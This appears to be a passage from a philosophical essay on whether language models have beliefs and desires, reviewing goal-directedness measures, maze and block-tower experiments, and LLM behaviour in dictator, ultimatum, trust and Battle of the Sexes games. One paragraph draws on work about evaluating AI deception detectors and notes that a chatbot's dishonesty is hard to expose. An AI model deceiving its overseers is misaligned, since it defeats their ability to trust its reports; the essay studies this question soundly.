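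An instance of the model can adapt within a session even though the model's settings stay the same. Someone might object that nothing in the model has changed, since the same settings turn a short text into "right" and a longer one into "left", and a look-up table with a move for every history could do the same. But a complete description of what a person would do after every possible experience would not change when she learned something either. When she learns, she acts differently the next time she is in a familiar situation, and an instance can do that too. This adaptation within the session is the relevant kind for explaining a move by a belief about the cheese. Stalnaker's condition on belief also requires it, because the supposed belief should depend on where the cheese is.

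### How much does a goal help to predict?

The adaptation criterion sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance and instead proposes a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour points to a given goal. This measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which assuming the goal improves predictions of the system's behaviour over random guessing.

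In their example a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, each equally often, and moves towards it or away from it. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. Because even a mouse that wants cheese may make mistakes, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that average utility. For a single decision, this policy chooses action *d* in situation *s* with probability

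π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β · E[*U* | *d*′, *s*])

E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of action *d*, and the sum runs over all available actions *d*′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. For a series of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues replace the expected utility with a value that takes later steps into account.

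The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(*D* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*, *n* is the number of options at each decision, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best β is log 2, because exp(log 2) = 2 and exp(−log 2) = 0.5, so the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess it is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.28 bits.

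| How often the mouse reaches the cheese | Score in nats | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident, and they suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to tell the two apart. The sign would not show why a mouse avoids the cheese, though. The mouse might hate cheese, or it might love cheese but always be wrong about which side it is on. To find out, an experimenter would have to correct any such mistake and see whether the mouse turned round.

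The score also depends on the conditions of the test. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always turns right scores the full 0.69 nats. Moving the cheese to the left would show that the mouse wasn't pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that measuring MEG after such changes, in the spirit of *Discovering Agents*, might separate real goals from ones that merely fit the original conditions.

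### Which goals go on the list?

Calculating the score requires a goal to test. A researcher who doesn't know what the system might be after can search a large class of utility functions and keep the one that best predicts the system's moves. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a grid world where a program had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to four, and tested an optimal program at each size. Its score for the reward they had set fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. The score for the best goal in the search stayed between 32 and 36.

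The score fell because more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the program is trying. The other score stayed high because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares. The narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its moves better than the full reward did. The goal that best predicts a program's behaviour can therefore differ from the goal its designers rewarded.

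A search over all possible goals would be worthless, because any fixed series of moves perfectly serves the goal of making exactly those moves. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, and they mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. For the same reason, they say, measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would not be very informative. The score may be misleadingly low if a researcher leaves the real goal off her list, so they don't treat a low score as proof that the system has no goal.

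Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see a more fundamental difficulty. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. An experimenter can test these distinctions by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal, but finer ones always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept much of this, but would add that a good fit is itself a real pattern in the system's behaviour.

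They also raise a problem that directly concerns games. Two mice look for the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the right response depends on which. When players reason about each other, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so the right response quickly becomes too hard to compute. An experimenter can avoid this by using a program with a fixed strategy as the opponent. The opponent is then part of the environment, like the ice, and she can calculate the score as usual. The result shows how the tested player responds to that opponent, but not how two adaptive players would respond to each other.

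### The thermostat's high score

A thermostat can score as high on MEG as the perfect mouse. It scores one bit per decision if it always switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and if these are the best choices for keeping the temperature steady.

MacDermott and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so they can accept that a thermostat has a little of it. They also prove that the score cannot exceed the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, which limits the score of a system with simple choices. But the limit rises with the number of decisions. A thermostat that makes one perfect decision a minute scores 1,440 bits in a day. A chess program that always found the single best move among thirty would score 4.9 bits per move, or about 196 bits in a game of forty moves.

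MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence, and these totals make sense on that reading. A day of correct switching is overwhelming evidence that the thermostat is not acting at random, but it is no evidence that the thermostat has desires, because nobody had proposed random action as the alternative explanation. Interpretationists would rule out a thermostat, as they do a thermometer, because its design already explains everything it does. A fairer test would compare the supposed goal with the best simple rule, such as "switch on below 19 degrees". The adaptation criterion provides this kind of comparison when someone rewires the heater.

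### Do language models use the abilities they have?

If a mouse misses the cheese, it may not want it or may not be able to smell it. MEG gives both mice a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate wanting from ability by measuring what each model could do before judging how hard it tried. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's abilities and resources for a given goal, and calculate it as

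(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if they are poor, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement contained a random error. Everitt and colleagues tested how well the model could measure by separately asking it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated which blocks it would have chosen with errors of that size. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but its towers average only 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random choice, so it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75.

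Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on this task and three others that involved planning or building two towers of equal height. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards than when measuring was its only job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

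The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable disposition. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved modestly but were still much worse than its measuring ability allowed. Telling it that its answer was unimportant made the towers worse.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they don't claim that the models had little desire for a tall tower. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, and a model that skips measurements may be serving those aims well. An experimenter could test this explanation by letting the model request fifty measurements in a single short command. A model that had been skipping measurements to save words should then take more of them, while a model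 that was indifferent to the tower would have no reason to.

The method also assumes that a model tries at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one, and that it understands how the small tasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, although on three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The results are also limited to one simulated world of blocks and to models from early 2025.

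### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, put a language model in the mouse's place. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model from 2025, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its choices got worse as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. But they found no statistically significant change in its performance when they rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't make a maze harder or easier, so we would expect its performance to stay the same if it had the goal of reaching the square.

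Next they added a key and a locked door. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken steps led towards the key. In another maze, the key lay on one of two equally short paths. The model picked it up in 67 percent of runs and reached the goal in 71 percent, slightly less often than the 76 percent in the same maze without a key.

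The useless key should have made no difference to a player who understood the maze and wanted only to reach the goal. The model may have had a second aim, collecting keys, which many video games reward. It may also have wrongly expected the key to be useful, since the prompt explained what keys and doors do. Its behaviour in these mazes fits both explanations, but adding to the prompt that the key opens nothing would help to distinguish them. If the model went for the key because it thought the key would be useful, it should now ignore it. If it still made detours to collect the key, we would have to attribute them to a desire for keys or to habit.

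Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activations, and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's steps were broadly consistent with this map. For a representationalist, the map and the steps together are better evidence of a belief about where the goal is than the steps alone, and the evidence would be stronger if altering the map inside the model changed the steps to match.

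## ChatGPT in the dictator, ultimatum and trust games

A model that picks up a useless key may want keys, or it may expect this one to open something. Experimental economists face the same ambiguity when they study people. Someone who offers a stranger half of a prize may care about the stranger, or she may expect him to refuse anything less. Economists tell these explanations apart by comparing games that differ in one respect, such as whether the stranger can refuse.

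In the dictator game, one player splits $100 between herself and another player, who must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a similar split, but the responder can refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. In the trust game, an investor with $100 sends any part of it to a banker. The experimenter triples that amount, and the banker decides how much to send back.

In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), Mei, Xie and colleagues had March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, play these games. The models also played a game about paying into a shared fund, a gamble in which the player opens boxes that may hide a bomb, and the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers ran thirty separate sessions for each role in the dictator, ultimatum and trust games. They compared the models' moves with those of 88,595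 people, mainly students, who had played on a teaching platform between 2015 and 2023.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gift in the dictator game | $26 | $35 | $50 |
| Average amount the banker returns out of $150 | $59 | $113 | $89 |
| Cooperates in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma | 45% | 77% | 92% |

As dictator, GPT-4 gave away exactly half every time, while people gave about a quarter on average. Mei and colleagues report that GPT-4's behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of a person picked at random, though not that it matched the average person's. Its answers mostly fell within the human range, but towards the generous end.

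Both models are several generations old, so how they played is a poor guide to how current chatbots play. Xie and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to five families of chatbots. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4's choices depended more on a game's structure, while those of Meta's Llama depended more on the story around it. Because models differ, claims about what a chatbot wants have to be specific to a model.

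### Wanting to give, or expecting a refusal

Suppose Ana offers $50 in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. Bea gives nothing as dictator but offers $50 in the ultimatum game.

Nobody could refuse Bea's division in the dictator game, so fear of refusal cannot have influenced it. She kept everything because she wanted the money and did not care whether the other player got any. If she wants the same thing in the ultimatum game, she must be offering $50 because of what she expects the responder to do.

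We can calculate how pessimistic she must be. Suppose she is sure that the responder would accept $50, which would leave her with $50. An offer of $20 would leave her with $80 if he accepted it, so she must think the chance of that is no higher than 50/80, or 62.5 percent; otherwise she would offer $20. By the same reasoning, she must think the chance that he would accept $40 is no higher than 50/60, or about 83 percent.

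Ana gave $50 in the dictator game when she could have kept all the money, which suggests that she cares about the other player or about fairness. But we can infer almost nothing about her expectations from her offer in the ultimatum game, because she would offer $50 whether she thought the responder would accept $1 or refuse $49.

GPT-4 played like Ana, making the same offer in both games. GPT-3.5 most often gave $30 as dictator and offered $40 in the ultimatum game, and its average offer rose from $35 to $45. People also offer more when the other player can refuse. GPT-3.5's gift as dictator suggests some concern for the other player, and the extra $10 suggests that it expected the other player to refuse a low offer. GPT-3.5 is the weaker model, but it provides better evidence of a belief than GPT-4 does because its two offers differ.

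This reasoning assumes that the model wants the same thing in both games, but the mention of a possible refusal may have made GPT-3.5 care more about fairness. An experimenter could check by telling it that the responder is a program that accepts every offer. If GPT-3.5 added the extra $10 to avoid a refusal, its offer should fall back to about $30. She could also tell GPT-4 that the responder refuses anything below $60. A player who usually favours an even split but understands the game should then offer $60, since $50 would leave both players with nothing.

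In the dictator game, GPT-3.5's average gift rose from $35 to $42 when Mei and colleagues mentioned a game host who handed over the money, and to $46 when they asked the model to explain its choice. The model may therefore have given partly to look generous. GPT-4 gave $50 in all these conditions.

A similar pair of games separates trust from generosity. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), a player has $10 and can send any part of it to a recipient, who gets three times that amount. The recipient can return some of the money in the trust game but not in the matching dictator game, and the sender knows this. Suppose she sends $6 in the trust game and $2 in the dictator game. The $2 suggests generosity, and the other $4 suggests that she expects repayment. A selfish player would send money only if she expected to get back more than a third of the tripled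 amount.

An investment is hard to interpret without the second game. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) notes that people typically send about half of their money, although a selfish banker would return nothing and a selfish investor who foresaw this would send nothing. GPT-4 invested more than most people did. It may have expected a good return, or it may have liked that the banker received three dollars for each dollar it gave up.

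### One weight for all the games

Mei and colleagues also looked for a single desire that would predict the moves in all the games. They assumed that a player maximises

*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

The weight *b* is 1 for a selfish player, 0 for a player who cares only about her partner, and 0.5 for one who wants the largest combined total. For each value of *b*, the researchers calculated the most a player with that weight could achieve against the people in their records, then measured how far the actual moves fell short of it. The shortfall was smallest at 0.5 for both models and at 0.6 for people.

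These figures suggest that the models cared as much about their partner's money as about their own. But in the dictator game, a weight of 0.5 makes every division equally good. An even split is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50, and keeping everything is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The weight therefore can't predict which division a player will choose, and it fits a person who keeps everything as well as it fits GPT-4.

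Mei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and try a second formula as well:

(*b* × √own payoff + (1 − *b*) × √partner's payoff)²

With *b* = 0.5, an even split is still worth 50, but keeping everything is now worth only 25. This formula does predict GPT-4's gifts, and a more selfish weight fits people better. The first formula describes a desire for a large total, and the second describes a desire for a total that both players share. GPT-4's gifts in the dictator game are better evidence for the second desire.

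In the ultimatum game alone, the best-fitting weight was 1, the selfish one, for both people and models. But about 92 percent of the human responders would have accepted $50, so offering that much also made sense for someone who wanted money for herself. Every weight from 0.5 to 1 predicts GPT-4's offers almost perfectly, so we can't tell from this game which weight is right, or conclude that GPT-4 became selfish when it had to make an offer.

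GPT-4's decisions as responder are harder to reconcile. It most often said it would accept as little as $1. A selfish player would do the same, as would one who cared about both players, since a refusal costs both of them money. In other sessions it demanded $50, which no value of *b* between 0 and 1 can explain. Refusing $40, for example, replaces payoffs of $40 and $60 with two zeros, which is worse on either formula. The formulas don't describe human responders well either, since fewer than a fifth would accept $1. Both formulas leave out the desire not to be treated unfairly, which many people will give up money to satisfy. GPT-4 may have had something like that desire in some sessions, or it may have misread a question about the least it would accept as a question about what would be fair.

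### After playing the other role

In some sessions, Mei and colleagues had a model play one role and then the other. After acting as responder, GPT-3.5 made higher offers as proposer, while GPT-4's offers stayed the same. After acting as proposer, GPT-4 was willing to accept less as responder. Both models invested more in the trust game after they had been the banker, and returned more as banker after they had been the investor.

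Goldstein and Levinstein take these changes as a sign that language models can use game theory to deal with other agents. A change in belief could explain the larger investments, since a model that has just returned a generous amount as banker may expect another banker to do the same. But the banker moves last and has nothing to predict, so new expectations about the investor cannot explain the larger returns. We would have to suppose that playing the investor changed what the model wanted.

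A simpler explanation for all these changes is that the model's earlier answer is part of the text it continues, and one generous answer may make another more likely. An experimenter could test this by having the model play a generous banker, then showing it the records of ten other bankers who returned almost nothing, and then asking it to invest. Its investments should fall if they depend on what it expects from bankers, but stay high if it is only repeating its earlier generosity. Mei and colleagues call their analysis of these effects far from systematic.

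### Changing the price of giving

A single even split could have many causes. Economists can learn more about a player's desires by varying what it costs her to give. Suppose a player has 100 tokens to keep or give away. In one round, each token is worth $1 to her if she keeps it and $2 to the other player if she gives it away. In another round, each token is worth $2 to her and $1 to him.

| | Tokens kept | Tokens given | Her money | His money |
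|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving is cheap | 80 | 20 | $80 | $40 |
| Giving is expensive | 20 | 80 | $40 | $80 |

When giving was cheap, she could have had the result she chose in the other round, $40 for herself and $80 for him, by keeping 40 tokens and giving 40. That would have left 20 tokens to make either of them richer. She chose $80 for herself and $40 for him instead, so she seems to prefer that result. But when giving was expensive, she could have had that same result for 80 tokens, again with 20 left over, and she chose $40 for herself and $80 for him. If she wants more money for both players, no ranking of the results fits both choices.

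Economists call this method revealed preference, because they take a choice to reveal that the player prefers what she chose to everything else she could afford. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out reversals like this one, including those that run through a chain of choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices satisfies the axiom if and only if it can be described by a utility function that is continuous, concave and always increasing.

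Afriat also proposed a score for choices that are nearly consistent, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It is the largest share of each budget that we can count without finding a reversal. In the example, we would have to shrink each budget from 100 to 80 tokens. The rejected result would then use up the whole budget, so the player could be indifferent between the two results. Her score is therefore 0.8, while perfectly consistent choices score 1.

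Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 decisions, each with 100 points to divide at randomly chosen prices. In one version the model divided the points between itself and another person. In the others it divided them between two risky assets, between money today and money in a month, or between meat and tomatoes. They repeated each version 100 times and gave the same kinds of task to 347 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the people in all four versions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's average consistency score above 0.997 in each, but notes that choices between only two goods are a fairly easy test.

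*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated this kind of test with four models. GPT and DeepSeek again scored higher than people, while the scores of Llama and Qwen may have fallen within the human range. All four scored significantly higher than simulated players who divided their points at random. This comparison matters because we could learn nothing about a model from a test that random players usually passed.

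A high score rules out random choice, but it does not show that the player weighs one person's money against another's. A program that always keeps 50 tokens and gives away 50, whatever the prices, would score 1. Its choices are perfectly consistent because they happen to maximise its own money multiplied by the other player's.

We can distinguish this program from a player with a real concern about payoffs by how the division changes with the price of giving. A player who wants both people to end up with the same amount would keep about 67 tokens when giving is cheap and 33 when it is expensive. A player who wants the largest total would give away all 100 in the first case and none in the second. The program would keep 50 both times. All three are perfectly consistent, so consistency alone does not distinguish them.

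The consistency also depends on how the choices are presented. GPT-3.5's scores fell significantly when Chen and colleagues stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose coherently between risk and return but often gave identical investments different weights when the investments' labels or positions changed. A utility function that describes a model's answers may therefore fail to describe its answers to the same choices presented differently.

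### Does typing a number count as acting?

A language model in the dictator game only produces text, and someone might object that this is not enough to justify crediting it with desires. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that people now do much of what they do in text, and that we would readily suppose that a person who spent her whole life typing had beliefs and desires. They add that the objection would not apply to every system, because engineers have already connected some language models to robotic arms.

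Games are important to Goldstein and Levinstein's argument because they give the typed moves a structure. A number typed into the ultimatum game is an offer whose consequences depend on someone else's reply, and a player can plan around that reply. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires require, but they do not think it settles the matter. They think coding agents, which are language models that write and test software over many steps, provide richer evidence. These agents break a task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails. An interpretationist can naturally explain this by what the agent believes about the program and what it is trying to build.

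But Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. Besides their worry that a coding agent borrows its goals from the user's prompt, they note that it starts each session afresh, so it never builds up a lasting set of beliefs. They add that its original training, later adjustments, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all shape its behaviour, with no clear order of priority. If competing tendencies describe the agent better than coherent desires do, an interpretationist has less reason to think it has desires.

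The doubt about borrowed goals is weaker in the dictator game than in a coding task. A programmer tells a coding agent what to build, whereas Mei and colleagues explained the rules of the game and asked the model how it would like to divide the money, without giving it a goal. Their only general instruction was that it was a helpful assistant. GPT-4 still split the money evenly when they told it to act as, for example, a mathematician or a journalist, so its disposition to split evenly did not depend on any particular role. That disposition may well have come from training that rewarded agreeable answers, but people acquire many of their desires from their upbringing, and we don't think that makes those desires unreal.

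Instructions influenced GPT-4 more easily when it played the responder. When told to act as a mathematician, it usually accepted as little as $1, and as a legislator it usually demanded $50. Here the instruction did affect what the model seemed to want. Goldstein and Levinstein's doubt applies to such cases, but a goal that comes from an instruction may still be a goal. A lawyer bargaining for a client wants a good settlement because the client asked for one, and we can predict her moves from that desire. She also has a lasting desire to do her job well, which explains why she adopts her clients' aims.

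It is less clear whether a model has anything like the lawyer's lasting desire. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 with instructions to be altruistic or selfish, asks whether a chatbot pursues a goal or merely reacts to the latest prompt. An experimenter could test this by giving a model a goal without naming the means, such as earning as many points as possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model that merely connects selfish instructions with selfish moves would defect from the start, whereas one that pursues the goal would cooperate early with an opponent who rewards cooperation and defect once it had nothing more to gain from cooperating.

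The lack of memory between sessions matters less for desires than for beliefs. GPT-4 divided the money evenly in session after session, so this disposition persisted across sessions. An instance loses what it learned during a session, such as that a certain responder refuses low offers, but a belief that lasts for ten rounds can still explain the moves in those rounds.

### Many desires fit the same moves

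In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that even if we knew exactly what an agent would do in every possible situation, its behaviour would fit many different combinations of preferences and degrees of rationality. This is a problem for any attempt to infer desires from behaviour.

Several explanations fit GPT-4's even splits. It may want an even split and be good at getting what it wants. It may want the most uneven split possible and be so irrational that it always chooses its worst option. Or it may want nothing and just have a habit of typing "50". We can extend each explanation to fit every other move the model would make.

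MacDermott and colleagues used a formula for imperfect players whose predictions depend only on the product of the player's competence, β, and the expected utilities. If we change the sign of both, the product stays the same, and so does every prediction. The formula therefore fits a competent player who wants cheese and a perversely incompetent one who hates it equally well. Doubling the utilities and halving the competence also leaves the predictions unchanged, so we cannot tell a careful player with weak desires from a careless one with strong desires.

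More games would not help, because the explanations predict the same moves in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough, because some of the absurd combinations are about as simple to describe as any that fit the behaviour. To infer desires from behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how rational the agent is.

Interpretationists and Stalnaker assume from the beginning that an agent that always did the opposite of what it supposedly wanted would not count as wanting it. This rules out a player that is always perverse, but we cannot infer from it which ordinary mistakes a player makes. For example, we cannot say whether GPT-4 demanded $50 as responder because it wanted fairness or because it misunderstood the question.

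Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, identify another difficulty, specific to language models. To infer an agent's beliefs from its actions, we need some idea of its desires. They argue that we usually have this for animals, because we know that animals need to feed, flee, fight and mate. When a dog creeps towards unattended food, we can assume it wants the food and infer what it believes about its owner. But we don't know what basic drives a language model has, or whether it has any, so we have to infer its desires and beliefs together from its actions alone.

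Developers train a language model to reduce its errors in predicting text. Smith and colleagues compare saying that the model therefore wants to reduce those errors to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Evolution favoured animals with high fitness, but animals do not think about fitness when they choose what to do. We could infer the model's desires from a game's payoffs if it simply wanted points, but GPT-4 gave half of the points away.

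Smith and colleagues also point out that a chatbot's actions are hard to separate from its words. We can often tell that a person is being dishonest because her actions contradict what she claims to believe, but a chatbot that only talks takes no other actions that we could compare with its words. This is a serious problem for the dictator game, because the money was fictitious. GPT-4 lost nothing by giving away $50, so its answer may show only what it would say about fair division. An experimenter could give the model something to lose by letting it exchange its points for hints on a difficult puzzle that it has to solve later in the session. If it still gave away half its points and used the rest for hints, the gift would be better evidence of a desire.

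Three further assumptions would let us draw conclusions from the games without knowing the model's basic drives. One is that the model wants the same things in two games played under the same conditions. We can then work out what it wants from the dictator game and use that to infer what it expects in the ultimatum game.

We would also have to assume that the model understands the game and that its mistakes are not systematic. Experimenters can partly test these assumptions. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 three questions about the rules and the consequences of certain choices, 25 times each, and it always answered correctly. If a model can identify which choice pays it more and still gives money away, it probably isn't doing so by accident.

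Finally, we would have to assume that the model believes the prompt's description of the other player. The experimenter can then set that belief, for example by stating which offers the responder will refuse, and attribute the remaining differences in the model's moves to differences in desire. This assumption is risky. Smith and colleagues warn that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role.

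Even with these assumptions, some ambiguity would remain. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether GPT-4 wanted equality or wanted to do what a fair person would do, if no game it could play would separate the two. But we could find out whether it wanted equal payoffs or equal numbers of tokens by changing the price of giving.

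## Language models that must take turns: the Battle of the Sexes

In the Battle of the Sexes, unlike in the dictator game, a player needs some idea of what the other player will do to get what she wants. The game takes its dated name from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together. She prefers football and he prefers the ballet, but each would rather go to the other's favourite than go out alone. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a newer name, Bach or Stravinsky. The players choose at the same time, and her payoff comes first in each cell.

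| | He goes to football | He goes to the ballet |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| She goes to the ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

If she thinks he will go to football with probability *p*, football is worth 10*p* to her and the ballet is worth 7(1 − *p*). Football is her better choice only if *p* is greater than 7/17, or about 41 percent. If she is sure that he is going to the ballet, she should go there too, however much she prefers football. An experimenter can therefore ask a player to predict her partner's move and check whether her own move fits the prediction. The single-round prisoner's dilemma doesn't allow this check, because defecting is the best move whatever the player believes.

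Over ten rounds, the players' totals depend mostly on how often they meet.

| | Her points | His points | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| They alternate together | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| Both always go to football | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| She always goes to football, he alternates | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| Each always goes to their own favourite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking turns earns the pair as many points in total as always going to football, and it splits them equally. People who play the game repeatedly often settle into this pattern. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) notes that taking turns is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If one player is going to alternate regardless, the other gets nothing in any round where she breaks the pattern.

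### GPT-4 keeps choosing football

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play two-player games against each other and some simple programs. Each player had two options, and each game lasted ten rounds. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all from 2022 or 2023, so the results are dated. In each round, the researchers gave each model the rules, the payoffs and the record so far, and it answered with a single token. They set the models to always choose their most probable answer.

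Across 144 different games, GPT-4 earned 85 percent of the points it could have won under ideal conditions, more than any other model. It did almost perfectly when the players' interests coincided, and worse in games like the Battle of the Sexes, where both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated. When another program defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. These moves match grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every later round.

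GPT-4 earned 90 points by refusing to forgive the program that defected once, and would have earned 72 if it had gone back to cooperating. But it does not seem to have wanted only points for itself, because it earned 80 against the constant cooperator when it could have earned 100 by always defecting. Fear of retaliation might explain why it cooperated in the early rounds, but not why it cooperated in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate.

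Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and it began to cooperate again after a defection. An accidental defection is weak evidence about what a partner will do next, so a change of belief would explain the return to cooperation. The remark may also have worked as a hint that the researchers wanted GPT-4 to forgive defections.

In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 played the role of the player who prefers football, against a program that alternated between the two options, starting with football. GPT-4 chose football every time. It made the same choice as its partner in five rounds and earned 50 points.

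GPT-4 still met its partner exactly half the time when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the two options, listed the options in a different order, or paid in dollars or coins. It also failed to alternate when they described the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. When they gradually changed the payoffs until the ballet gave GPT-4 more points, it switched to choosing the ballet every time. Its moves therefore had counterfactual stability with respect to the payoffs, because they depended on the points and not on the labels, but they did not adjust to the partner's alternation.

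GPT-4 could give way, though. Against a program that always went to the ballet, it went there too in six of the ten rounds.

Later models varied in how well they coordinated. By the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes in *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet players coordinated almost perfectly, pairs of GPT-4o players coordinated moderately well, and pairs of Llama 3.1 405B players remained largely uncoordinated.

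### Did GPT-4 expect its partner to alternate?

Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern by asking it to predict its partner's next move during the game. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. When they showed it the same match as a game between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3.

They then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own. It alternated from round 5 onwards, met its partner in eight rounds and earned 71 points instead of 50. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played the Battle of the Sexes against the version that predicted first also scored more points and met their partner more often than those who played against ordinary GPT-4.

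So GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves and act on its predictions, but it did so only when asked for a prediction. There are at least three ways to explain this.

GPT-4 may have had no belief about the alternation when it was choosing. It had to answer in a single token, and it may have worked out the pattern only when asked about it. On Stalnaker's definition, a player who wants points and believes that her partner is about to go to the ballet is disposed to go there herself. GPT-4 was not disposed to do this, so if it wanted points, it did not have the belief. The instance whose text contained a prediction could still have had a belief that the instance without one lacked.

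A variant of this explanation is that GPT-4 chose sensibly given a cruder belief, one that left out the order of its partner's moves. Suppose a player notices only how often her partner has chosen football. Against the alternator, that share never falls below one half, and football is her best response whenever the share is above 41 percent. She will therefore choose football in all ten rounds, as GPT-4 did. If her partner always chooses ballet, the share soon drops and she switches to ballet, as GPT-4 did in most rounds. She also behaves like GPT-4 when the payoffs change, because a share of one half is always enough to make the option that pays her more her best response.

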